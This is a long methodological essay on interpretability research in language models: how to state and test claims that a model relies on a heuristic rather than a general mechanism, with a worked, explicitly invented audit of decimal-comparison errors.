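Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format.

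This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The shared neurons are in the later layers, where many of them directly raise the score of a particular answer. Copying their activity from a run that produced 75 may simply copy the answer 75. The same correction could occur if the model calculated the sum differently for each format but used the same neurons to output it. The experiments left the attention heads and earlier layers in place, so they can't rule this out.

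On average, only 31% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although most matched some of the same kinds. The results therefore support a shared final stage of arithmetic more strongly than a shared method of calculation.

### When many heuristics amount to a general mechanism

A general mechanism can consist of simple parts. The column addition taught in school is a set of small rules about digits and carrying. A combination of parts is general if it gives the right answer across the whole task. If the coarse and fine pathways in the example always give the correct range and last digit for numbers below 100, together they are a general mechanism for adding such numbers. If they stop working for larger numbers, they are only a heuristic for addition as a whole.

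By this standard, the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B fall short, since the model makes mistakes even on numbers it can read as single tokens. But a perfect score on those numbers wouldn't show how the model adds. A large enough collection of separate rules could cover every problem in a limited range and give the same answers as an algorithm. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs new inputs on which the separate rules should fail.

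Long chains of carrying are one possibility. In 77,778 + 22,222 = 100,000, the carry from the last column changes every digit to its left. If the digits are random, about 1 in 22,000 sums of this length has a carry that travels from the last column through all the others. A model could fail on every one of these sums and still score above 99.99% on a random test. The addition and subtraction models in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) have "six nines" (99.9999%) accuracy, which is too high for a model that fails on all of them.

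A failure on 77,778 + 22,222 could also come from the length of the numbers, especially in models that split long numbers into several tokens. The investigator should therefore include controls such as 77,777 + 22,222, which has the same length but needs no carrying. The investigator should also vary the number of consecutive carries. A model that carries correctly 98% of the time at each step should still get about 90% of five-carry sums right. If accuracy instead drops sharply once a chain of carries is longer than two digits, the model probably uses rules that consider only a few digits at a time.

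Researchers who train their own model can run a stricter test by leaving all sums with a result between 150 and 180 out of the training data. A model that relies on a separate rule for each range would have had no chance to learn the rule for this one, so it should do much worse there than on either side. A model that adds digit by digit, or by rotating around circles, should do about as well inside the gap as outside it. The result would apply only to that model, because a language model trained on web text has probably seen sums in every range below 1,000.

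## Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

Leaving a range of sums out of the training data is a good test because a model that learned separate rules should get different results on those sums from one that learned a general way of adding. Many claims about partial reliance don't make such definite predictions. Suppose a researcher writes that a model "partly uses a heuristic, depending on the input". The claim is true whether the model gives the heuristic's answer to 10% of conflict sentences or 90%. It is also true if the researcher expected long sentences to trigger the heuristic but short ones do, because the answers still depend on the input. Only a model that always or never gave the heuristic's answer would seem to contradict the claim, and even then the researcher could reply that the test had missed the right inputs.

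### A hypothesis that fits every network

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a neural network is best understood as many heuristics that feed into one another. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data. One example adds 5 to the evidence for "dog" whenever dog ears and a dog's snout are present. The term is broader than "shortcut", because a heuristic in this sense need not fail on any input.

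A reader replied that this definition makes it easy to decompose everything a network does into heuristics. The post counts any arithmetic operation as a heuristic, and a network's computation consists of arithmetic operations, so no experiment could find a network that isn't a bag of heuristics. The post's author acknowledged that an unlimited bag of heuristics can account for almost anything, but argued that people will be able to understand the heuristics, a claim that could turn out to be false. The reader objected that this claim doesn't follow from the definition, because a computer is hard to understand even though it is made of logic gates that are easy to understand.

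The reader also suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five earlier ones and influence fewer than five later ones. A network that couldn't be decomposed within these limits would refute the hypothesis. The author preferred to do more experiments before committing to any limits. That is reasonable for an early idea, but until someone sets limits, experiments can't support the hypothesis either, because no result could refute it.

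In the same discussion, one participant saw GPT-4's higher accuracy on shift ciphers with small shifts as evidence of noisy reasoning. The author answered that heuristics for shifting letters, combined in a limited way, would produce the same pattern. Accuracy alone couldn't settle this, but the author suggested that looking inside the model for separate components that turn *a* into *b*, *b* into *c*, and so on might. Finding a single component that shifts every letter would count against the author's explanation.

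### The parts of a refutable claim

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation precise if its predictions are concentrated on a small share of the possible outcomes. A precise claim is more useful if it is true, and evidence can more easily refute it if it is false. The table shows a precise version of the vague claim "the model partly relies on the nearest noun, depending on the sentence".

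| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Model and version | One named, saved version of the model, set to always print its most probable word |
| Population of inputs | English sentences from a published list of templates, with a subject and nearest noun that differ in number and two to eight words between subject and verb |
| Heuristic and rival | Matching the verb to the nearest noun, as opposed to finding the subject and matching the verb to it |
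| Assignment rule | The nearest noun determines the verb if and only if four or more words separate subject and verb |
| Measure | Answers that agree with the nearest noun, divided by all answers, including unusable ones |
| Predicted size | 85% to 100% of long sentences (four or more words) and 0% to 15% of short ones |
| Refuting result | A share outside either range on 200 new long sentences and 200 new short ones |

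The version matters because models that behave alike can work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) swapped the states of attention heads to find how many heads carry the information that determines a model's answer. In one small language model, the number needed for 95% of swaps to succeed went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%. A claim that is true of one saved version may therefore be false of another with the same accuracy.

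If a claim specifies the population of sentences it covers, a researcher cannot dismiss an unwelcome result from that population by saying that the sentences were of the wrong kind. A success also supports the claim only for that population, since a rule that works for template sentences may fail on newspaper text.

The predicted range should allow for chance variation in the sample. A model that follows the nearest noun in 90% of all long sentences would fall below 85% in a sample of 200 only about 1% of the time. A model that follows it in 80% of them would reach 85% about 4% of the time. With 20 sentences instead of 200, both mistakes would be much more common.

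### What an assignment rule has to beat

An assignment rule could simply list the conflict sentences on which the model gave the heuristic's answer. Such a list would fit those sentences perfectly but predict nothing about any others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data used to build it from its fruitfulness, which is its success on data that weren't available then. Testing fruitfulness therefore requires new inputs.

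A rule that looks more principled than a list can have the same fault. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 sentences, a model gives the heuristic's answer at random with probability 0.7. The investigator records ten yes-or-no properties of each sentence, which can combine in 1,024 ways, and predicts the more common answer for each combination. If the sentences are spread randomly over the combinations, this rule will be right about 87% of the time on the original sentences, even though the properties have no bearing on the model's answers. On new sentences it will be right about 64% of the time, which is worse than the 70% achieved by always predicting the heuristic's answer.

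The investigator should therefore limit how complicated the rule may be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalise an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary. They give each explanation the score:

score = log(probability of the data under the explanation) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. Suppose an assignment rule gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.95. With logarithms to base 2, a correct prediction adds −0.07 to the score and a wrong one adds −4.32, so correcting one error gains 4.25 bits. An exception such as "unless the sentence mentions a kitchen", chosen from about a million possible exceptions, takes 20 bits to specify, so adding it raises the score only if it corrects at least five errors.

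Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. In practice, it is easier to set a limit before the test, such as one property and one boundary.

An investigator should also compare the assignment rule with two simpler hypotheses. One is that the model always follows the heuristic on conflict sentences, or never does. The other is that every conflict sentence has the same probability of getting the heuristic's answer. If the model gives the heuristic's answer on 72% of the long sentences and 68% of the short ones, a constant rate of 70% predicts the answers almost as well as a rule based on length. If it gives the heuristic's answer on 97% of all the sentences, "the model follows the nearest noun" is simpler than a rule about exceptions and almost as accurate. The assignment rule is worth stating only if it predicts new answers clearly better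 than both simpler hypotheses, which the investigator can check by comparing the probabilities that each hypothesis gives to those answers.

### Finding structure in noise

Some methods return an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

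The paper repeats the experiment with BERT, using random parameters instead of trained ones. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to eliminate because a random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and a classifier can learn to use it. Successfully reading a property from the activations is therefore weak evidence that training taught the network to compute it.

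The recommended safeguard is to run the whole analysis on versions of the network or data from which the supposed mechanism is missing. If B such runs produce k results at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 control runs gives a result as strong as the real one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. These controls often take little compute, because shuffling labels or randomising part of a trained network requires no new training.

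The same test works for an assignment rule. The investigator shuffles the model's answers among the sentences, searches again for the best property and boundary, and records how well the new rule fits. If shuffled answers often produce rules that fit as well as the real one, the original fit is not evidence of a pattern. The investigator has to repeat the full search after each shuffle, because testing only the property chosen the first time ignores all the properties that the original search rejected.

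Passing such a test is only weak evidence for a rule, as the paper acknowledges. A rule that beats shuffled answers may still use a property that is only correlated with the one the model responds to.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a method that finds real structure may not find a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every group of neurons.

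In interchange interventions on the same network, two candidate algorithms for XOR both had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, and each fit in several different places. Many parts of the network could also compute XOR without the rest, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations. A perfect IIA for one algorithm therefore doesn't rule out a different algorithm that also has a perfect IIA.

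Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the model. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, in which two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

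Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation can be useful without being unique if it predicts what the model will do or helps people control it. A publisher who wants to know which sentences to proofread can use either of two explanations if both predict the same errors. But this reply doesn't help a researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm, because that claim implies that the alternatives are wrong.

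*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one. Testing with additional kinds of intervention may then rule some of them out. Dropping inconvenient tests can't rule out any, because an explanation that passes all the tests also passes any subset of them.

A researcher can also limit the claim to what the explanations not yet ruled out have in common. For the network that adds three numbers, the claim would be that a location controls what the first two numbers contribute, not that it holds their sum.

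It is hard to say how often this problem affects large language models, because nobody can check every group of neurons in one the way Méloux and colleagues did in their small networks. But large models have many more components that could duplicate one another's functions, so there is little reason to expect unique explanations for them.

### Interventions without a stable target

A claim about mechanism must also specify what the experimenter will change inside the model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a falsifiable claim requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. Many current claims do not meet these requirements. Changing a supposed feature may affect several behaviours at once, or have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also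 influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the cause.

For example, Lee and colleagues cite a study that found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat conversations, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Likewise, the effect of disabling the attention heads that made Qwen sensitive to irrelevant numbers depended on the kind of cue.

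The meaning of a unit can be as uncertain as its effects. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and ask whether it chose the masculine form because the person is a doctor. Suppose that in the training data all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men, and that one neuron is active in exactly those sentences and determines the choice of "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would be evidence of bias, or it might detect men, which would not. More sentences of the same kind can't settle the question, so the neuron needs a cue-conflict test, using sentences about female doctors and male nurses.

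A researcher could extend the claim about the nearest noun to mechanism by naming one attention head and making two predictions. The first is that replacing the head's state for "cabinets" with its state for "cabinet" will change "are" to "is" in at least 80% of the long sentences, but in at most 10% of any short sentences where the model produces "are". The second is that the same replacement will change at most 2% of the model's answers to unrelated questions. This second prediction tests whether the head has a specific role, since damage to an important general-purpose component could also change the verb.

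### Thresholds fixed in advance

A researcher who chooses a standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the results meet. If 63% of swaps succeed, the researcher can report "most swaps succeeded" as a confirmation, even if they had hoped for 90%. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues for choosing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly weaken a claim that misses one.

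McCann used four thresholds to test an explanation of a small network that tracks nested brackets. Under one of them, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of disabling each component had to exceed 0.99.

One threshold limited how far the network's probabilities could differ from those of the correct algorithm. The measured difference was 1.74 times the limit, so the explanation failed. It would also have failed if the difference had been a thousand times the limit, so a report should give the measured value alongside the threshold.

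The explanation met the other three thresholds, but it could hardly have failed them. McCann built it from the trained network, so its parameters had to match the network's. The correlations also had to be nearly perfect, because the method used to predict the effects is mathematically equivalent to measuring them, apart from small numerical errors. McCann points this out and treats these results as checks that the software works. When McCann used one network to predict the effects in others trained separately, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

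McCann had originally planned a different prediction method, which had produced correlations between −0.632 and 0.585 in five networks, far below the threshold. McCann had good technical reasons for replacing it and reported the change. But fixing a threshold achieves little if the researcher can still change the measure. Researchers have to fix both in advance, along with the inputs and the rule for excluding answers.

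A threshold can also be too easy to meet. Before running the test, the researcher should work out what score is possible without the supposed mechanism. In the example with inputs p and q, always answering "false" scores 75%. Lan and colleagues warn more generally that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they recommend treating such standards as one part of a study's evaluation.

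### How many trials a claim needs

Once a threshold is fixed, the experimenter needs to know how much evidence is enough to show that a model exceeds it. He et al. give a general answer. They define a certificate as a rule that lets the experimenter stop after any trial and declare a claim established, where the probability of ever declaring a false claim established is at most α.

Whether a certificate is possible depends on the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. If the experiment gives the same results for that mechanism as for the true one, no amount of data can certify the claim. Otherwise, He and colleagues measure how well the experiment separates the two by D*, the average information per trial when the experimenter divides the trials among the available tests in the best way. A certificate that is sure to establish the true claim eventually needs, on average:

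number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

The simplest case is a claim about one rate. Suppose each conflict sentence gets the heuristic's answer with probability p, like the toss of a biased coin, and the claim is that p exceeds a threshold q. The nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim has a rate of exactly q, so:

D* = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are natural. If p is 0.65 and q is 0.5, each heuristic answer is 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 times as likely under the true rate as under the threshold, and each other answer is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 times as likely. The average information per trial is:

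0.65 × log(1.3) + 0.35 × log(0.7) ≈ 0.0457

With α = 0.05, the evidence has to favour the claim by a factor of 1/0.05 = 20. Log(20) is about 3.00, and dividing that by 0.0457 gives about 66 trials. The table shows how this minimum changes with the true rate.

| True rate | Information per trial | Minimum trials on average to show that the rate exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.495 | 6 |
| 0.65 | 0.0457 | 66 |
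| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 600 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 15,000 |

Near the threshold, the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold. Showing that a true rate of 0.55 exceeds 0.5 takes about nine times as many trials as showing that 0.65 does, because the gap is a third as large. Even a high rate needs many trials if the claim's threshold is close to it. Showing that a true rate of 0.90 exceeds 0.85 takes at least about 275 trials, over four times as many as showing that 0.65 exceeds 0.5.

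A claim that passes its test has not been refuted, but it may still be false. The rewritten claim about the nearest noun fails if the model follows that noun in fewer than 85% of 200 long sentences. A model with a true rate just under 85% would still pass about half the time. Establishing that the rate exceeds 85% requires more data or a true rate well above 85%.

The formula assumes independent trials. Ten rewordings of one sentence count as fewer than ten independent trials if the model tends to treat them alike. Switching and chance can also produce the same rate, so a certified average can't distinguish them.

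Some tests provide no information about which procedure a model uses. When the nearest noun and the subject are both singular or both plural, D* is zero, and even a million such sentences can't distinguish the procedures. A similar case from He and colleagues uses two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without. At a certain delay, their outputs have the same probabilities for every input, so recording only the outputs can't distinguish the networks, however many trials are run. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

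### Registering the cost of a claim

He and colleagues tested their method on seven language models with 0.4 billion to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks included recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. They used a pilot study to choose their claims and predict how much testing each one would take to certify, and they recorded the claims and predictions before collecting the main data. Each trial in the main data was an interchange intervention on a new pair of prompts.

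They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had recorded beforehand, although they had expected this for only 80%. Researchers can therefore estimate in advance whether they can run enough interventions to establish a claim.

All 223 claims had the same form: swapping at most a certain number of attention heads is enough to change the answer as predicted in more than a certain share of cases. They are about how few heads can control an answer, not about whether the model uses a heuristic or a general mechanism. The success rate doesn't show that 99% of claims about mechanisms are true, because He and colleagues chose claims that had already succeeded in the pilot study and ran only those they had the resources to test.

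The usual alternative is to estimate a success rate on a batch of prompts and draw the conclusion from it. When He and colleagues did this in six smaller models with 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time, partly because they tested many sets of heads on the same prompts, so some set was likely to exceed the threshold by luck. Using their certificates, they accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

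In the tests where He and colleagues could calculate the theoretical minimum number of trials exactly, the typical certificate required 3.5 to 19 times that number. A researcher who can run only 66 trials should therefore not expect to certify a true rate of 0.65.

The wording of a claim also affects how much work it takes to establish. An experimenter can show that some pair of heads is enough by finding one that works, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between about 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. Claims about heuristics differ in the same way. One convincing example can establish that "the model follows the nearest noun in some sentences", but that claim rules out very little.

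The assignment rule in the rewritten claim makes two predictions, and both have to hold. Suppose the nearest noun determines the verb in 95% of the long sentences and 5% of the short ones. Showing that the first rate is above 85% takes at least about 59 new long sentences on average, and showing that the second is below 15% takes as many short ones. Showing both therefore takes at least about 118 new sentences on average, and probably several times as many in practice.

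## A worked audit from raw counts to a written claim

Some language models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. One heuristic that gives this answer is "more digits after the point means larger". The general mechanism compares the digits place by place. Schoolchildren make the same mistake. According to the University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers*, about 40% of Australian Year 5 pupils and about 5% of Year 10 pupils generally pick the longer decimal as the larger.

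It is unclear how many current models do this. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such errors pervasive, while Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, report that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. The example audit below, including all its counts, is invented.

A single pair of numbers can't establish that a model uses the heuristic. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in a question-and-answer format but correctly in another format. In the question-and-answer format, it also compared 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25 correctly, although the heuristic gives the wrong answer for all three pairs. The paper describes the formats inconsistently, and its 1,000 runs per format repeat one question at a setting that removes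 nearly all randomness, so they provide little more evidence than one run. An audit needs to test many different pairs in one fixed format.

### The items and the counts

The investigator writes 400 conflict items, each with a different pair of numbers, in which the number with more digits after the point is the smaller one. The whole-number parts differ in 200 items, as in 8.35 and 9.2, and match in the other 200, as in 9.8 and 9.11. Half of the items list the longer number first, because a model may answer by position. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always did so when Yuchi and colleagues asked them to compare numbers in different notations.

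The controls are 400 pairs with equal digit counts, such as 9.83 and 9.27, for which the heuristic gives no answer. The model answers each item once at its default settings.

| Whole-number parts | Heuristic's answers on conflict items | Errors on control items |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Match | 130 of 200 (65%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Both groups | 140 of 400 (35%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

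The figure in "The model relies on the heuristic 35% of the time" is calculated correctly, but it isn't the model's rate in either group. The same model would have a rate of about 11% with 40 matching pairs and 360 differing ones, and 59% with 360 matching and 40 differing.

### Correcting for errors that mimic the heuristic

Each question has two possible answers, so any error on a conflict item looks like the heuristic. The controls show that the model makes some errors when the heuristic can't be responsible. Let h be the share of conflict items on which the heuristic determines the answer, and suppose that the model errs on the others as often as on the controls. Then:

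observed rate = h + (1 − h) × error rate

Solving for h gives:

h = (observed rate − error rate) / (1 − error rate)

When the whole-number parts differ, h = (0.05 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0. When they match, h = (0.65 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.63. The ten heuristic answers in the first group are no more than ordinary errors would produce.

This is a special case of a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends for language models that sometimes make mistakes when grading answers. The full correction also allows for errors in the other direction, which in the audit would mean that the model sometimes slips while applying the heuristic and gives the right answer by accident. If it did so 5% of the time, h would be (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.67.

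The correction assumes that the error rate on the controls also holds for the conflict items. It might not, because numbers of unequal length may be harder to compare for reasons unrelated to the heuristic. If ordinary errors affected 20% of the matching conflict items, h would be 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.56, so the heuristic would still determine more than half of the answers. The first group provides some evidence that unequal length alone doesn't cause many errors, since its numbers also differ in length and the model got only 5% of the items wrong. But the model can answer those items by comparing only the whole-number parts, so they don't test how well it lines up the digits after the point.

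A different assumption about how the two mechanisms interact gives a different measure of reliance. Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making*, studied people who had to guess whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. His description sounded like an engineer, but he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They assumed that the heuristic determines the answer only when the person fails to apply the rule about group sizes. If C is the probability that the rule works and A the probability that the heuristic supplies an answer, then:

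heuristic's answers on conflict items = A × (1 − C)

correct answers on agreeing items = C + A × (1 − C)

In the agreeing version of the problem, the group has 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For decimals, an agreeing item is one like 9.83 and 9.2, where the longer number is also larger. Suppose the model gets 98% of such items right when the whole-number parts match. Then C = 0.98 − 0.65 = 0.33 and A = 0.65 / 0.67 ≈ 0.97. On this account, the heuristic produces an answer on 97% of items, and the general mechanism overrides it on a third of them.

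The first correction predicts 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.95 ≈ 98% correct on agreeing items, so it fits the same result. An investigator who reports "63% reliance" or "97% reliance" must therefore specify whether the figure measures how often the heuristic determines the answer or how often it is available.

### Confidence intervals

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that most question-and-answer evaluations of language models report no margin of error. The usual formula for calculating it works poorly on small samples. In simulations with 100 questions in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gives no heuristic answers, the formula produces an interval of zero width, as if the rate were certain.

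Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p on n items, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. A model with no heuristic answers on 200 items would get an interval from 0% to 1.9%.

The interval for h also has to include the uncertainty in the error rate. For m control items and an error rate e, the margin is approximately:

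1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × e(1 − e)/m) / (1 − e)

The table uses the formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues, which adds a small adjustment for sample size.

| Whole-number parts | Observed rate | 95% interval | h | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% | 0 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Match | 65% | 58.2% to 71.3% | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |

The interval for the overall rate of 35% is 30.5% to 39.8%, which contains neither group's rate.

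Biologists have long used the same correction, called Abbott's formula, to allow for responses in an untreated control group. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, criticised correcting the rate but keeping its original margin of error, because this makes the result look more reliable than it is. In the first group of decimals, keeping the original margin would shorten the interval for h from 0–0.05 to 0–0.03.

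With few controls, a corrected figure may be too uncertain to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied this kind of correction to the difference between two conditions, with 48 checked answers for each. The interval ran from −0.146 to 0.197, so the difference could be positive or negative. More checked answers would have narrowed the interval, but the paper points out that the correction would still assume that the error rates carry over to the items of interest.

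### Three hypotheses and 200 new items

The investigator noticed the difference between the groups after seeing the answers, so it needs a test on new items. Before collecting them, the investigator writes down three hypotheses:

- All-or-nothing: the model always follows the heuristic on conflict items, or never does.
- Constant rate: every conflict item has a probability of 0.35 of getting the heuristic's answer.
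- Two rates: the probability is 0.05 if the whole-number parts differ and 0.65 if they match.

The new set has 100 conflict items per group. The model gives the heuristic's answer to 7 of the items with different whole-number parts and to 61 of those with matching whole-number parts.

Taken literally, the all-or-nothing hypothesis fails at once, since the model gave both kinds of answer. A fairer version allows 5% of the answers to be slips. The investigator can then compare all the hypotheses by their log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to the answers the model actually produced. For each item, the investigator takes the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed answer, and adds up the results:

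constant rate: 68 × log(0.35) + 132 × log(0.65) ≈ −128.3

two rates: 7 × log(0.05) + 93 × log(0.95) + 61 × log(0.65) + 39 × log(0.35) ≈ −93.0

| Hypothesis | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Always the heuristic, with 5% slips | −398.9 |
| Never the heuristic, with 5% slips | −210.5 |
| Constant rate of 0.35 | −128.3 |
| Rates of 0.05 and 0.65 | −93.0 |

Values closer to zero are better. The last two differ by about 35.3, so the observed answers are e^35.3, or about 2 million billion, times as probable under the hypothesis with two rates as under the constant rate. The ratio is this large because it is the product of 200 per-item ratios, whose geometric mean is 1.19. Most of the difference comes from the first group, where the constant rate predicted about 35 heuristic answers and the model gave 7.

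For comparison, *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* assigned a person to a strategy only if that strategy's log-likelihood exceeded the next best by more than 3, a gap it treats as substantial evidence.

The comparison only ranks the hypotheses, so the best one may still fit the data poorly. Rates of 0.05 and 0.65 predict 5 and 65 heuristic answers, with standard deviations of about 2 and 5, so the observed counts of 7 and 61 are well within the expected variation.

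Under a simpler assignment rule, the heuristic determines the answer whenever the whole-number parts match, and never otherwise. With 5% slips, this rule scores −145.7, worse than the constant rate, because it makes the 39 correct answers in the second group very improbable. Psychologists who classify people by strategy often let the error rate vary from person to person but keep it constant across questions, as in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*. The error rate estimated from the first 400 items is 20%, and using it raises the rule's score to −108.4. That is still well below −93.0, because the rule's error rate isn't constant across items. It was wrong on 7% of the new items in one group and 39% in the other.

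### What the counts leave undecided

The audit shows where the heuristic's answers occur but not why the model gives them on only about two thirds of the matching pairs. The investigator may have misidentified the heuristic. The University of Melbourne summary distinguishes pupils who judge decimals by length alone from pupils who read the digits after the point as a whole number. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer in which a small Qwen model used the whole-number reading, reasoning that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8.

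Both rules give the wrong answer for 9.8 and 9.11. For 9.5 and 9.03, the length rule picks 9.03, but the whole-number reading compares 5 with 3 and picks 9.5, which is correct. If 70 of the original 200 matching pairs were like 9.5 and 9.03, a model that applied the whole-number reading every time would get those 70 right and the other 130 wrong. The investigator can check this by sorting the existing answers by type of pair, then test any pattern on new pairs.

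If the whole-number reading doesn't explain the 65%, the model may be choosing between the two mechanisms based on some other property of the pairs, blending them, or giving the heuristic's answer at random with a probability of 0.65 on every pair. The variance test, with ten rewordings of each pair, can show whether some pairs get the heuristic's answer more often than others.

If the pairs differ, the next step is to edit single inputs. Writing 9.8 as 9.80 makes the two numbers equally long without changing the correct answer. If the model blends, the score for the correct answer should then rise on nearly every pair. If it switches, the score should rise only on pairs where the heuristic determined the answer. This test requires access to the model's probabilities. A control edit that adds a zero to both numbers would show how much the extra digits matter by themselves.

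### The written claim

Before collecting the 200 new items, the investigator also fixed a range for each group: 55% to 75% heuristic answers if the whole-number parts match and at most 10% if they differ. If the true rates are 65% and 5%, a sample of 100 falls outside the first range about 3% of the time and outside the second about 1% of the time. The final claim contains the parts of a refutable claim and the limits of the evidence:

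> This claim covers one saved version of the model, at its default settings and with one fixed prompt. It applies to pairs of positive decimals from a published list, in which the number with more digits after the point is the smaller one. On new pairs with matching whole-number parts, the model named the longer number as the larger in 61 of 100 cases (95% interval 51% to 70%). On new pairs with different whole-number parts, it did so in 7 of 100 (3% to 14%), close to its 5% error rate on pairs of equal length. The prediction was 55 to 75 such answers in the first group and at most 10 in the second. Counts outside those ranges would have refuted it, and so would a constant rate of 35% that predicted the new answers as well as the two separate rates. The results support the conclusion that unequal length, or something that accompanies it, causes most of the model's errors on pairs with matching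 whole-number parts. They do not show whether the model counts the digits after the point or reads them as a whole number, or whether it switches between methods, blends them or answers by chance on those pairs.

It would be too strong to write, "The model doesn't understand decimals and just picks the number with more digits." If that were true, the model would give the heuristic's answer on every conflict item, but it answered 132 of the 200 new ones correctly. Wrong answers also can't establish that the model lacks an ability. Yuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of seven small models to tell which of two numbers in different notations was larger. The classifiers were over 90% accurate, although the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information when they answer.

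The claim "The number of digits sometimes influences how the model compares decimals" would be too weak. It would be true whether 1 or 399 of 400 answers came from the heuristic. Readers also couldn't learn from it that the model is more reliable on pairs like 8.35 and 9.2, where its error rate was 5%, than on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where it was 65%.
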